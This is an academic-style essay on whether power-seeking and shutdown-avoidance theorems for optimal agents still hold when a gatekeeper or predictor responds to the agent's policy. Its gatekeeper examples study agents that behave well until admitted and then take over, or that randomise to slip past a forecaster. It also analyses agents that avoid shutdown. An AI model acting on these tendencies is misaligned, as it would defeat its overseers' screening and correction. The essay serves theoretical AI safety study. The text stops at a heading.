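# Power-seeking theorems and environments that respond to an agent's policy

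## What the power-seeking theorems prove and what they assume

According to several theorems about sequential decisions, most goals make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open and avoid shutdown. Do these theorems still hold when the agent's payoffs depend on its policy as well as its actions, for instance because someone predicts its behavior and reacts before it acts?

The theorems formalise an older idea, instrumental convergence. Stephen Omohundro in 2008 and Nick Bostrom in 2012 argued that some means are useful for almost any goal. An agent that wants to cure a disease and an agent that wants to win at chess both do worse if they are switched off and better with more computing power. A capable AI system might therefore resist shutdown or gather resources even if nobody gave it a desire to do either. Sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador replied that such fears attribute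 human drives to machines. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) studied the question without relying on psychology. They fixed an environment, varied the goal, and asked what optimal behaviour looks like across all the goals.

### States, actions and policies

The theorems apply to Markov decision processes (MDPs). These are the standard model in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. An MDP has a finite set of states, which are the situations the agent can be in, and a finite set of actions. The transition probability $P(s' \mid s, a)$ is the chance that the agent lands in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. The reward function $R$ assigns a number to each state.

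A policy $\pi$ is a rule that gives the agent's action in every state, including states it never reaches. A discount rate $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 sets how much future rewards count, with a reward $t$ steps away given weight $\gamma^t$. When $\gamma$ is near 0, rewards beyond the next step count for very little. At $\gamma = 1$, policies are compared by their long-run average reward per step, so rewards that last only for a while don't affect the comparison. A policy is optimal if no other policy earns more from any starting state.

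In the example used throughout, an agent stands outside a building. It can stay out for good (O), or go in and then either cooperate with the people there (C) or take over (T). All three outcomes are permanent, so in MDP terms they are terminal states, where every action leads back to the same state. For now, the door is open to anyone.

### Options and POWER

Turner and colleagues describe what an agent can do with visit distributions. Follow a policy from some starting state and record, for each state, the discounted number of visits:

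$$f^{\pi,s}(\gamma) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \, \mathbb{E}[e_{s_t}]$$

Here $e_{s_t}$ is a list with a 1 for the state the agent occupies at time $t$ and a 0 for every other state. For an agent that goes in and cooperates, the discounted number of visits is 1 for the starting state, $\gamma$ for the inside and $\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$ for C. An option is a visit distribution that the agent can bring about by following some policy, and $F(s)$ is the set of all options at state $s$.

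The example has four deterministic policies but only three options. Two of the policies stay out, though one would cooperate if it were inside and the other would take over. Since neither goes in, their visit distributions are identical, and the formalism treats them as one option.

The value of a policy is the dot product $f \cdot r$, where $f$ is the policy's visit distribution and $r$ is the reward function written as a vector. For a given policy, the environment affects only $f$ and the goal only $r$. The proofs rely on this separation throughout.

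POWER measures how well placed an agent is at a state when its goal could be any of many:

$$\mathrm{POWER}_D(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\right]$$

$V^*_R$ is the highest value the agent can obtain from $s$ under reward function $R$, and $D$ is a probability distribution over reward functions. The formula subtracts the reward at $s$ because the agent can't control where it already is, and the fraction in front keeps the number finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently from the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. Then O has POWER 1/2, the mean of a single draw. The inside of the building has POWER 2/3, the mean of the larger of two draws, because an agent there can choose whichever of C and T has the higher reward. One action seeks more POWER than another if the expected POWER of the state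 it leads to is higher.

### What "most" means, in three outcomes

These numbers depend on the distribution. If $D$ contains only a reward function that pays at O and nowhere else, no state has more POWER than O. Turner and colleagues get round this with permutations. Take any reward function, shuffle which states receive which rewards in every possible way, and collect the results; the collection is the function's orbit. A comparison holds for most reward functions when, in every orbit, at least as many members make it strictly true as make it strictly false. (The formal definition covers distributions over reward functions too, of which a single reward function is a special case.)

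In the example, suppose the three final outcomes have rewards of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, and nothing else matters. There are six ways to assign these rewards. In two of them, O gets the 10, so the agent should stay out. In the other four, C or T gets the 10, so the agent should go in. Keeping options open is therefore optimal in four of the six rankings, and this holds for any three different rewards.

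Swapping rewards gives the same count. If a ranking has O on top, exchanging the rewards of O and C puts C on top, and exchanging those of O and T puts T on top. Each ranking that makes staying out optimal therefore yields two that make going in optimal, and no two rankings yield the same one. So going in is optimal for twice as many rankings as staying out.

The general proof has the same shape. Let $N$ be the set of options behind a narrow action and $W$ the set behind a wide one. $W$ contains a copy of $N$ if some exchange of pairs of states, $\phi$, turns every option in $N$ into an option in $W$. Suppose that the narrow action is strictly better under rewards $r$. Then, for the swapped rewards $\phi r$:

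$$\max_{f \in W} f \cdot \phi r \;\ge\; \max_{f \in \phi N} f \cdot \phi r \;=\; \max_{f \in N} f \cdot r \;>\; \max_{f \in W} f \cdot r \;\ge\; \max_{f \in \phi N} f \cdot r \;=\; \max_{f \in N} f \cdot \phi r$$

Under the swapped rewards, the far left is the best the wide action can do and the far right is the best the narrow action can do, so the wide action now wins. The two equalities hold because relabelling the visits and the rewards together leaves their product unchanged, and because making the same exchange twice undoes it. The strict inequality in the middle is the supposition. The two weak inequalities hold because $W$ contains everything in $\phi N$, and the best member of a set is at least as good as the best member of any subset. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so each reward function that favours the narrow action is paired with a separate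 one that favours the wide action. At least as many reward functions therefore favour the wide action as favour the narrow one.

This covers a choice between two actions. When the agent has other actions, the swap must leave the options they lead to unchanged, and many of the theorems' detailed conditions exist to guarantee that.

### The theorems of Turner and colleagues

Proposition 6.9 is about keeping options open. It applies when, at state $s$, the options that begin with action $a$ contain a copy of the options that begin with action $a'$. If the agent cannot return to $s$ after taking $a'$, then for most distributions over reward functions, $a$ leads to at least as much expected POWER as $a'$. If the agent can get from $s$ to the states reachable after $a$ or $a'$ only by taking one of those actions (or an action with the same effects), then $a$ is at least as likely as $a'$ to be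 optimal, again for most distributions. Both results hold at every discount rate. When $a$ also offers an extra option that is uniquely best for some reward function, the reverse tendency does not hold, so the two actions are not merely tied.

The two sets of options must match exactly, including in their timing. The building example fails this test because an agent that stays out reaches its final outcome after one step, while an agent that goes in needs two, and relabelling states can't change the number of steps. The proposition would apply if staying out meant first walking down the street and then arriving at O. Turner and colleagues describe these symmetries as hard to satisfy.

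Theorem 6.13 avoids the problem by considering only the long run. It applies to average reward, the $\gamma = 1$ case, and replaces visit distributions with recurrent state distributions, which record the share of time the agent spends in each state in the limit. Let $D_1$ and $D_2$ be two sets of these long-run outcomes, both reachable from $s$. Suppose that $D_1$ contains a copy of $D_2$, and that the other long-run outcomes that could be uniquely best share no states with either set. Then, for most distributions over reward functions, ending up in $D_1$ is at least as likely to be average-optimal as ending up in $D_2$. The building meets these conditions because its only long-run outcomes are O, C and T.

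Corollary 6.14 applies to shutdown when shutdown is modeled as a terminal state, as it often is. Suppose there are at least two states in which the agent could remain forever. For any one of them, most reward functions make it average-optimal to end up somewhere else, and with at least three such states the tendency is strict. The corollary gives no reason to expect a robot to avoid a particular spot in the middle of a room, because the robot can pause there and move on. But an agent can't leave a terminal state, so to end up elsewhere it must never enter that state. Turner and colleagues give the example of Pac-Man. If he goes left, a ghost kills him and the game is over, and if he goes right, he can still reach thousands of other long-run outcomes. Average-optimal play therefore tends to avoid the ghost, even though most of the reward functions look nothing like the game's real score.

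The corollary supports going in, because that move leaves two outcomes within reach, but it doesn't show that taking over is usually optimal. Applied to T instead of O, it shows that most reward functions make it optimal to end up somewhere other than taking over, since only two of the six rankings put T first.

Actions that lead to more POWER are not always more likely to be optimal. In one environment that Turner and colleagues construct, with independent uniform rewards and $\gamma = 1$, one action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3, while another leads to a state with POWER 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3. This can happen because POWER is an average, so large gains under a minority of goals can raise it without changing which action is usually optimal. The two measures do agree when two actions lead to separate sets of long-run outcomes and one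 set contains a copy of the other. This situation seems reasonably common where actions are irreversible.

"Most" is also only a count of the reward functions in an orbit. Some of them may be far more likely than others to describe a real system, since designers try to specify good rewards. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, and also that their results cover only optimal policies in finite, fully observable environments. They expect the main conclusions to hold beyond these restrictions, and they conjecture that far-sighted optimal agents tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they prove neither.

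### Agents that are not optimal

Trained systems in complicated environments are rarely optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) removed the restriction to optimal agents. The swapping argument still works as long as changing some parameter of the agent's decision procedure can move its choice from one set of outcomes to another.

Let $p(X \mid \theta)$ be the probability that a procedure with parameter $\theta$ produces an outcome in the set $X$. The parameter might be a utility function, or the reward function that developers use in training. The procedure is retargetable from $A$ to $B$ if there is a permutation $\phi$ that reverses the order whenever $A$ is more likely: if $p(A \mid \theta) > p(B \mid \theta)$, then $p(B \mid \phi\theta) > p(A \mid \phi\theta)$. Pairing off votes as before proves that, for such a procedure,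 every orbit contains at least as many parameters that make $B$ more likely than $A$ as parameters that make $A$ more likely than $B$.

More permutations mean a stronger tendency, which the earlier paper had left as an open question. If $n$ permutations each move the choice from $A$ to $B$, and their results never coincide, then parameters that make $B$ likelier outnumber those that make $A$ likelier by at least $n$ to one. Ignoring ties, $B$ is therefore likelier for at least half the orbit when there is one permutation, and for at least two thirds when there are two, as in the building example.

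Turner and Tadepalli run this count for a Pac-Man who can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple, which has the same structure as O, C and T. Carried over to the building, with payoffs of 10, 5 and 0, the results for several decision rules are these:

| Decision rule | Rankings where going in is likelier | Rankings where staying out is likelier | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the best outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 |
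| Choose the worst outcome | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Boltzmann choice (better outcomes exponentially likelier) | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| Pick at random among outcomes worth at least 3 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Pick at random among all outcomes | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Always choose O | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The second row is surprising because an agent that minimises its utility has the same tendency as one that maximises it. This happens because two of the three outcomes lie behind the door, whatever the agent is looking for. Only the last rule lacks this tendency, since it ignores its parameter and always lands on O. The result holds for any rule whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the available outcomes, provided that the permutations map the whole menu of outcomes onto itself. The permuted parameters must also be ones that the agent could have, which matters when somebody screens agents by their parameters.

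For learning systems, the argument is less formal and uses the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge. DQN, an early deep reinforcement learning algorithm, explores too poorly to leave the first room, so no choice of reward can retarget it to the rooms beyond. Developers could probably retarget a stronger explorer such as Go-Explore to those rooms, which contain far more game screens than the first. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will generally be more retargetable, because people want methods that can train agents for many different tasks. Their speculation is plausible but rests on a few examples.

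### Decision trees

An agent in an MDP has a rather special kind of goal, a sum of rewards collected state by state. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) uses decision trees instead. The agent passes through choices and chance events until it reaches one of finitely many final outcomes, and it may assign any utilities to those outcomes. Each strategy yields a lottery, meaning a probability distribution over outcomes, and each branch of the tree offers a set of lotteries. The agent maximises expected utility, so in this respect Tarsney assumes more than Turner and Tadepalli do. Its utility function is drawn at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, rules out no region of possible utility functions, and almost surely yields one that isn't indifferent between all outcomes.

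A branch confers more power if it offers more lotteries, and Tarsney considers several meanings of "more". If the wider branch offers every lottery that the narrower one does and some others, a random agent is strictly more likely to choose it. If it extends the narrower set in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. The version closest to the MDP theorems requires only that the wider branch contain a relabelled copy of the narrower one, and then a random agent is at least as likely to choose it. This last result follows from two facts. A branch and its exact relabelled copy are equally likely to be preferred because the draw of utilities is symmetric, and adding lotteries to a set cannot lower the best expected utility in it. Together, these facts give the weak inequality from the swapping argument.

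Tarsney applies this to survival. A destroyed agent has only one lottery available, which is whatever the world does without it. With a little idealisation, a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, so surviving never shrinks its set of available lotteries. Free information doesn't shrink the set either, because an agent can always act as if it had not looked.

But many pairs of branches can't be ranked by power. Suppose there are three possible outcomes. On the first branch, the agent can rule out one outcome of its choice, leaving even odds between the other two. On the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 3/5, leaving the others at 1/5 each. An agent that is content with any outcome but one chooses the first branch, where its expected utility is 1 rather than 4/5. An agent that wants only one outcome chooses the second, where its expected utility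 is 3/5 rather than 1/2. We can't predict the choice without knowing which kind of agent is more likely. Tarsney thinks predictions of an agent's choice are most reliable when it could get absolute or nearly absolute power, because the ability to bring about almost any outcome is attractive under almost any utility function.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, disputes the implications of the MDP theorems on other grounds. He argues that a tendency to avoid shutdown falls well short of a drive to disempower humanity. He also argues that a designer could make most permuted goals favor shutdown by replacing the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep. He adds that one can infer little about the goal training gives an agent from the number of permuted goals under which it would resist shutdown.

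### What the proofs take for granted

Thorstad's objections leave the mathematics standing. A different worry concerns three assumptions inside it.

The theorems assume that transitions do not depend on the agent's policy. The probabilities $P(s' \mid s, a)$ depend only on the state and action, and the chance events in Tarsney's trees have probabilities set in advance. In the building, the door opens the same way for an agent that would take over as for one that would cooperate. If a guard instead admitted visitors based on a forecast of what they would do inside, two agents could take the same action at the door and end up in different places. An MDP with these states cannot represent this, but a more general model, the Newcomblike decision process, can.

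The list $r$ gives each state one reward, which is the same for every policy, so an agent at O receives the same reward whether it would have cooperated inside or taken over. Tarsney likewise assigns utilities to final outcomes. If people pay or penalise an agent for what they expect it would do, the payoff at O is no longer a single number, and shuffling rewards among states no longer covers all the ways payoffs can vary.

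The weak inequalities assume that adding an option leaves the other options unchanged. The best member of a larger set is guaranteed to be at least as good only if the old members are still there with their old values. The guard at the door breaks this assumption for an agent that ranks T above C and C above O. He expects the agent to take over and turns it away, so it gets O. If T were removed, the same agent would walk in and get C.

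## What it means for payoffs to depend on a policy

An MDP has no place for what the guard at the door reacts to. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues (2021), in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, made a place for it with the Newcomblike decision process (NDP). Like an MDP, an NDP has finitely many states and actions and a discount rate. But its transitions and rewards take the agent's policy $\pi$ as an input:

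$$T(s, a, \pi) \quad \text{and} \quad R(s, a, s', \pi)$$

$T$ gives the next state, possibly at random, when an agent with policy $\pi$ takes action $a$ in state $s$. $R$ gives the agent's reward when this action leads to state $s'$. Policies may randomise, and $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes $a$ in $s$. An MDP is the special case in which neither $T$ nor $R$ depends on $\pi$.

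Both functions also cover actions that the policy never takes. So we can ask what would happen if an agent that always cooperates took over just once, while everyone still expected it to cooperate.

For payoffs to depend on an agent's policy, someone or something usually has to form expectations about the agent and act on them. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) mentions other agents, predictors, markets, users and institutions.

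### Newcomb's problem

The model takes its name from a puzzle that the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds a thousand dollars and an opaque box that holds either a million dollars or nothing. The agent can take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or both boxes (two-boxing). A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected one-boxing, or left it empty if she expected two-boxing.

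Bell and colleagues replace the thousand with 5 and the million with 10, and let the agent randomise. Let $q$ be the probability that the policy one-boxes. The opaque box is then full with probability $q$, as it would be if the predictor ran a copy of the agent once and predicted that the agent would do the same. One-boxing yields $10q$ on average and two-boxing yields $5 + 10q$. Under any fixed policy, two-boxing is therefore better by exactly 5.

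The value of the policy as a whole is

$$q \cdot 10q + (1-q)(5 + 10q) = 5 + 5q$$

This rises with $q$, so the best policy one-boxes every time and earns 10. An agent that always two-boxes earns 5.

The two results are consistent because comparing the actions holds the policy fixed, and with it the chance that the box is full, while comparing policies lets that chance change. In an MDP the two comparisons can't conflict, because an agent that takes an inferior action in some state it visits can always do better by switching. The Bellman optimality equation, on which most of reinforcement learning relies, expresses this fact. Bell and colleagues point out that the equation fails in Newcomb's problem, where the optimal policy takes an action worth 10 even though the other action is worth 15 under that same policy.

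Philosophers still disagree about which choice is rational for an agent already standing in front of the boxes, but the arithmetic doesn't depend on the answer.

### Death in Damascus

In 1976, Allan Gibbard and William Harper described a case in which the predictor is Death. He will come for you tomorrow, and you can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. He has already gone to the city where he expects you to be, and you survive only if he is wrong.

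In Bell and colleagues' version, survival is worth 10 and death 0. If the policy stays in Damascus with probability $q$, then Death waits there with probability $q$. Staying pays $10(1-q)$, fleeing pays $10q$, and the policy's value is

$$q \cdot 10(1-q) + (1-q) \cdot 10q = 20q(1-q)$$

This is 0 when $q$ is 0 or 1 and peaks at 5 when $q = 1/2$, so an even mixture is the only optimal policy. But every MDP has an optimal policy that doesn't randomise.

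Randomising helps here because Death knows the odds but not how the coin lands. In most versions of Newcomb's problem, as Bell and colleagues say in a footnote, the predictor forecasts the act itself with some fixed accuracy, and the agent can't randomise unpredictably. That version fits an ordinary MDP because the payoffs depend only on the act. If the predictor's accuracy is $p$, the expected payoff is $10p$ for one-boxing and $5 + 10(1-p)$ for two-boxing, so one-boxing is better when $p$ exceeds 3/4.

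If the predictor foresees the act perfectly, one-boxing pays 10 and two-boxing pays 5, so an agent that one-boxes with probability $q$ earns $5 + 5q$, as before. Each policy therefore has the same value in both versions of Newcomb's problem, but what each action pays under a given policy differs. If the predictor knows only the odds, an agent that always one-boxes would get 15 by two-boxing just once, and an agent that always two-boxes would get nothing by one-boxing just once. If she foresees the act, the same deviations would earn 5 and 10. The change of predictor matters more in Death in Damascus, because a Death who foresees the act always finds you, and every policy earns 0. Bell and colleagues think that a predictor who knows the odds is more realistic for AI, since a program can at least act pseudo-randomly, while somebody who has its source code may still be able to predict the distribution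 it draws from.

### Three gatekeepers

The building now has a gatekeeper at its door. An agent can still stay out (O), but to cooperate (C) or take over (T) it must first ask to enter. If she refuses, the outcome is also O. She wants to keep out agents that would take over, so she needs some basis for deciding which agents to admit.

**The gatekeeper scans for the ability to take over.** Suppose that taking over requires a tool, which the agent carries and can throw away before it reaches the door. The gatekeeper turns away anyone who has the tool. Whether the agent has it is part of the state, so an MDP can represent this with two states outside the door, one with the tool and one without. An agent with the tool ends up at O whatever it does, while an agent without it can choose between O and C. Once inside, the agent can only cooperate, so admission leads straight to C in the model. With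 independent uniform rewards, the state with the tool has POWER 1/2, the same as O when the door was open to anyone, and the state without it has POWER 2/3, the same as the inside of the building in that case.

The theorem on keeping options open still holds, and here it favours giving up the ability to take over. Exchanging the two states outside the door turns the only option of an agent that keeps the tool into one of the two options of an agent that throws it away. The timing matches too, so Proposition 6.9 of Turner and colleagues applies at every discount rate. For most distributions over reward functions, throwing the tool away leads to at least as much POWER and is at least as likely to be optimal. This happens because the options that count are futures the agent can bring about, and an agent that never gets through the door can't bring about T.

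**She checks the agent's record.** Suppose instead that the agent first works in an outbuilding, where it can behave or steal, and the gatekeeper admits only agents that behaved. Her decision depends on the past, but one extra bit in the state is enough to record whether the agent stole. *Implementation and Comparison of Solution Methods for Decision Processes with Non-Markovian Rewards* describes the same device for rewards that depend on history. To reward an agent only the first time it reaches a goal, the 2012 paper adds at most one bit to each state, which records whether the agent has reached the goal before.

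An agent with a clean record can still reach O, C or T, while one that has stolen can only reach O. There are six ways to assign rewards of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes. For an agent that cares only about where it ends up, behaving is strictly better in the four that rank C or T first and makes no difference in the other two. So the theorems predict good conduct in the outbuilding but not afterwards, because an agent that ranks T first will behave there, then go inside and take over.

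*Reward Machines* (2020) attaches a finite automaton to the environment to track whatever part of the history matters for reward, but a finite automaton can't count without an upper bound. The state needs only four values for a gatekeeper who refuses anyone with three offences: none, one, two, and three or more. If the gatekeeper instead weighs all the good deeds of an agent's life against all the bad ones, the state may need infinitely many values, and the MDP theorems cover only finite state spaces.

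**She forecasts what the agent would do.** This gatekeeper cares about neither tools nor records. She forecasts what the agent would do once inside, and this is a fact about its policy. For an agent that doesn't randomise, the results are as follows:

| At the door | Once inside | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Stays out | Would cooperate | O |
| Stays out | Would take over | O |
| Asks to enter | Would cooperate | C |
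| Asks to enter | Would take over | O |

An MDP with these states allows only one probability of admission after asking, so it can't fit both of the last two rows. For the NDP, let $c$ be the probability that the policy would cooperate inside. Suppose the gatekeeper runs a copy of the agent once and admits the agent if the copy cooperates. Then asking leads inside with probability $c$ and to O with probability $1-c$.

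Take an agent for which T is worth 10, C is worth 5 and O is worth 0. If it asks to enter, it expects

$$c \cdot \big(5c + 10(1-c)\big) = 10c - 5c^2$$

This is highest at $c = 1$, where the agent always gets in, always cooperates and earns 5. Once inside, it would gain another 5 by taking over, just as the one-boxer would gain 5 by also taking the second box.

For other goals the best policy randomises. If T is worth 10, O is worth 5 and C is worth 0, asking has an expected value of $5 + 5c - 10c^2$. This peaks at 5.625 when $c = 1/4$, whereas an agent that doesn't randomise can get at most 5. With $c = 1/4$, the agent is admitted a quarter of the time, when the copy cooperates, and then takes over three times out of four. A stricter gatekeeper could keep this agent out by refusing any agent with a nonzero chance of taking over. But then an arbitrarily small change in the policy could reduce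 the probability of admission from 1 to 0.

### A test for policy-dependence

We can generalize from the three gatekeepers to a test. We hold the state and the action fixed and change only what the agent would do in other states, or how likely it is to take each action in this one. If this changes the probabilities of the next states or rewards, the environment is policy-dependent.

In Newcomb's problem, the expected payoff of two-boxing rises from 5 to 15 as $q$ rises from 0 to 1, even though the action stays the same. Similarly, the forecasting gatekeeper's answer to the same request changes with what the agent would do inside. The other two gatekeepers don't make the payoffs depend on what the agent would do. One scans for tools and turns away an agent that carries the tool but would never use it, while the other checks records and turns away a thief who has reformed.

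Whether an environment looks policy-dependent can depend on what the model includes in the state. Suppose the gatekeeper can't read the agent and instead revises her opinion of it after every visit. If the state includes her opinion, this is an ordinary MDP. If the model leaves her opinion out, and the agent has followed one policy for years, her opinion will roughly match the policy, and the environment will look policy-dependent. But when the policy changes, a forecaster reacts at once, while a gatekeeper who relies on memory needs time to catch up. Real cases can mix the two. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) studies environments that depend both on the current policy and on what the environment was like before.

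### Games and Stackelberg commitments

An opponent makes an environment policy-dependent if she learns the agent's strategy and responds to it. If she instead plays a fixed strategy, or moves after seeing what the agent did, the state and the action still determine the probability of each outcome.

Game theorists study this case as the Stackelberg game, in which a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees the commitment and picks a best response. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, works through a small example. The leader chooses U or D and the follower chooses L or R, with the leader's payoff listed first:

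| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **D** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Whatever the follower does, U gives the leader one more than D. So if both move at once, the leader plays U, the follower plays L, and the leader gets 1. If the leader can commit to D, the follower switches to R and the leader gets 2. The leader does better still by committing to a mixture. If it plays U with probability 0.49 and D with probability 0.51, the follower still prefers R, and the leader's expected payoff is $0.49 \cdot 3 + 0.51 \cdot 2 = 2.49$. As the mixture approaches even odds, this payoff approaches 2.5.

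The last gain depends on what the follower sees. If the follower sees only the action the leader has drawn, it will answer U with L and D with R, so randomising can't earn the leader more than 2, and the leader faces an MDP. If the follower sees the mixture but not the draw, the leader faces an NDP, because the payoff from the same action, U, rises from 1 to 3 when the probability of D passes one half.

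From the leader's side, a Stackelberg game is an NDP in which the environment consists of rational followers. NDPs in general don't require the other agents to be rational. Bell and colleagues give the example of drivers around a self-driving car, who probably don't reason well about rare events such as crashes and who rely on a simplified idea of how the car behaves. The drawback of this generality is that an NDP can be used to advise only one agent, while game theory can be used to advise or predict all the players at once.

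Best responses also tend to change abruptly, as the follower's does at even odds, where she is indifferent. If she chooses R there, the leader has an optimal commitment worth 2.5. If she chooses L, the leader gets 0.5 at even odds and has no optimal policy, because other odds can bring it arbitrarily close to 2.5 but never all the way. Game theorists often assume that the follower breaks such ties in the leader's favor, and they call the result a strong Stackelberg equilibrium. *Pure or Unstable* (Bulinski, White and Nguyen, 2026) proves that this assumption matters in nearly every game where mixing is optimal. For almost all payoffs, the leader's best commitment is unique, and if it is a mixture, the follower has another reply that is just as good for her and worse for the leader.

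Bell and colleagues work mainly with continuous NDPs, in which small changes to the policy cause only small changes in transitions and rewards. A continuous NDP always has an optimal policy. They argue that continuity is realistic in many cases, since even a predictor with access to the source code may have to estimate the agent's probabilities by sampling. Their argument seems right for the gatekeeper who runs one copy of the agent. It is less convincing for institutions with cut-offs, like the stricter gatekeeper, although noise in the forecast would smooth out some of the jumps.

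### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies a machine learning version of the problem, in which deploying a predictive model changes the data it then has to predict. For example, a bank might train a model on past loans to estimate who will default. Applicants then work out which factors the model uses and rearrange their finances, so the old correlations stop holding. A distribution map $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ gives the distribution of the data that appear after the bank deploys a model with parameters $\theta$.

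Whether a bank's lending payoffs are policy-dependent depends on what we call an action. If the action is a single loan decision, they are. An applicant's figures and the bank's decision don't settle the chance of repayment, because the bank's overall rule affects which people end up with such figures. If the action is the deployment of a model, the payoff depends on the action alone. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) takes this second view and describes the setup as a special case of an MDP, whose actions are the models one could deploy.

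*Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) extended the idea to agents that act over time. Deploying a policy $\pi$ produces an MDP $M(\pi)$ with its own transitions and rewards. This setup is an NDP in different notation. A policy is performatively optimal if it earns the most after the environment has responded to it. It is performatively stable if it is optimal in the environment it produces.

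Their example has one state and two actions. If the policy plays $a$ with probability $\theta$, then $a$ pays $1/2 - \epsilon\theta$ and $b$ pays $1/2 + \epsilon\theta$, for some small positive $\epsilon$. Always playing $b$ is stable and earns 1/2 per step. Playing $a$ with probability 1/4 earns an average of $1/2 + \epsilon/8$, even though $a$ then pays less than $b$. The stable and optimal policies also differ in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxing is stable and one-boxing is optimal. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that most research in this area has looked for stable policies by retraining repeatedly. The optimal policy is more like a Stackelberg commitment than the stable policy is. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) make this comparison for predictive models in a survey also titled *Performative Prediction*.

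Performative reinforcement learning usually relies on assumptions that NDPs don't need. Mandal and colleagues assume that the environment changes smoothly with the policy. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) drops smoothness for some results and lets the learner draw a policy at random before each episode. The environment then responds to the policy drawn, not to the probability of drawing it. This is Conitzer's distinction again. Somebody in Damascus who tosses a coin to choose between the policies "always stay" and "always flee", and lets Death see which came up, earns 0, whereas adopting the single policy of tossing a coin on the day earns 5.

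For their convergence results, Mandal and colleagues describe a policy by the discounted time it spends on each state-action pair. When they convert this description back into a policy, they assume that the agent chooses each action with equal probability in any state it never reaches. An agent that stays outside the building has the same description whether it would cooperate or take over inside, so an environment that responds only to this description could not reward one disposition and penalize the other. An NDP could, because its transitions and rewards depend on the whole policy. The visit distributions in Turner and colleagues' proofs also omit what the agent would do in states it never reaches.

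## Which steps of the proofs fail and which survive

Visit distributions leave out what a forecasting gatekeeper reacts to, but much of the argument survives because it does not involve transitions. Turner and colleagues prove their central lemmas for arbitrary finite sets of vectors, so the same lemmas cover both visit distributions and long-run outcomes. The MDP matters when they fill these sets with options and when they interpret the result.

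We can therefore replace the MDP with an NDP and check each step that relies on the MDP. Turner and colleagues don't consider policy-dependence, so the NDP results below are new derivations from their lemmas, not published theorems. The same goes for the gatekeeper calculations.

### When only the transitions depend on the policy

Suppose that the agent's policy can affect where it ends up, but each state still has a single reward, the same for every agent that arrives there. The forecasting gatekeeper fits this description if refusal costs the agent nothing beyond leaving it at O. The steps of the proof then fare as follows:

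| Step | In an NDP with rewards attached to states |
|---|---|
| Each policy has one visit distribution $f$, and its value is $f \cdot r$ | Survives |
| Relabelling visits and rewards together leaves values unchanged | Survives |
| The best member of a set is at least as good as the best member of any subset | Survives |
| Each reward function that favours the narrow action has its own partner that favours the wide one | Survives |
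| A diagram of the states shows which options exist | Fails |
| Behaviour in unvisited states has no effect | Fails |
| Some deterministic policy is best from every state | Fails |
| The Bellman equation carries results from one discount rate to another | Fails |

The top row survives because we can look at one policy at a time. Once we fix $\pi$, the transition function $T(s, a, \pi)$ depends only on the state and the action, as in an MDP. Changing the policy may change the transition probabilities in ways no MDP allows, but each policy still has one visit distribution, and the goal enters only through $r$.

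The swapping argument still works without further assumptions. Let $F_a$ be the set of options of all policies that take action $a$ at the starting state, and define $F_{a'}$ similarly for $a'$. If $F_a$ contains a relabelled copy of $F_{a'}$ and the relabelling leaves the options for other actions unchanged, then $a$ is at least as good a first action as $a'$ for most reward functions, just as in an MDP.

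The shutdown result survives in the same way if its condition is read more strictly. The agent must be able to bring about the permanent states with certainty, given how the environment responds to its policy, and it isn't enough that the environment contains them.

### From the diagram to the options

In an MDP, we can read the agent's options off a diagram. If one arrow leads from the door to the inside of the building and another leads from the inside to T, some policy follows both.

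If the door has a gatekeeper who forecasts perfectly, some agents that ask get inside, and an agent that takes over inside reaches T, so both arrows belong in the diagram. But no deterministic policy follows both, because the gatekeeper turns away every agent that would take over once inside.

The difference can be large. Suppose there are a hundred ways to take over, each a separate permanent outcome, in addition to C and O. If the door is open to anyone, going in is best unless O has the highest reward of all 102 outcomes, so it is best for 101 of every 102 rankings. With a perfect gatekeeper, a deterministic agent can bring about only O and C, and it ends up inside for half of the rankings. So we can infer little about the strength of the tendency from the size of an environment until we know which outcomes the forecaster lets each policy reach.

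Decision trees have the same problem. In Tarsney's model, an agent's ranking of branches doesn't depend on the larger tree around them or on the agent's past choices. Considered alone, the branch that begins inside the building offers both C and T. But when an agent at the door faces a perfect forecaster, the same branch offers only C. Tarsney's argument about relabelled copies still works if we list the lotteries that whole strategies produce from the start of the tree, but it fails if we attach a fixed list of lotteries to each branch.

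### Steps that use more of the MDP

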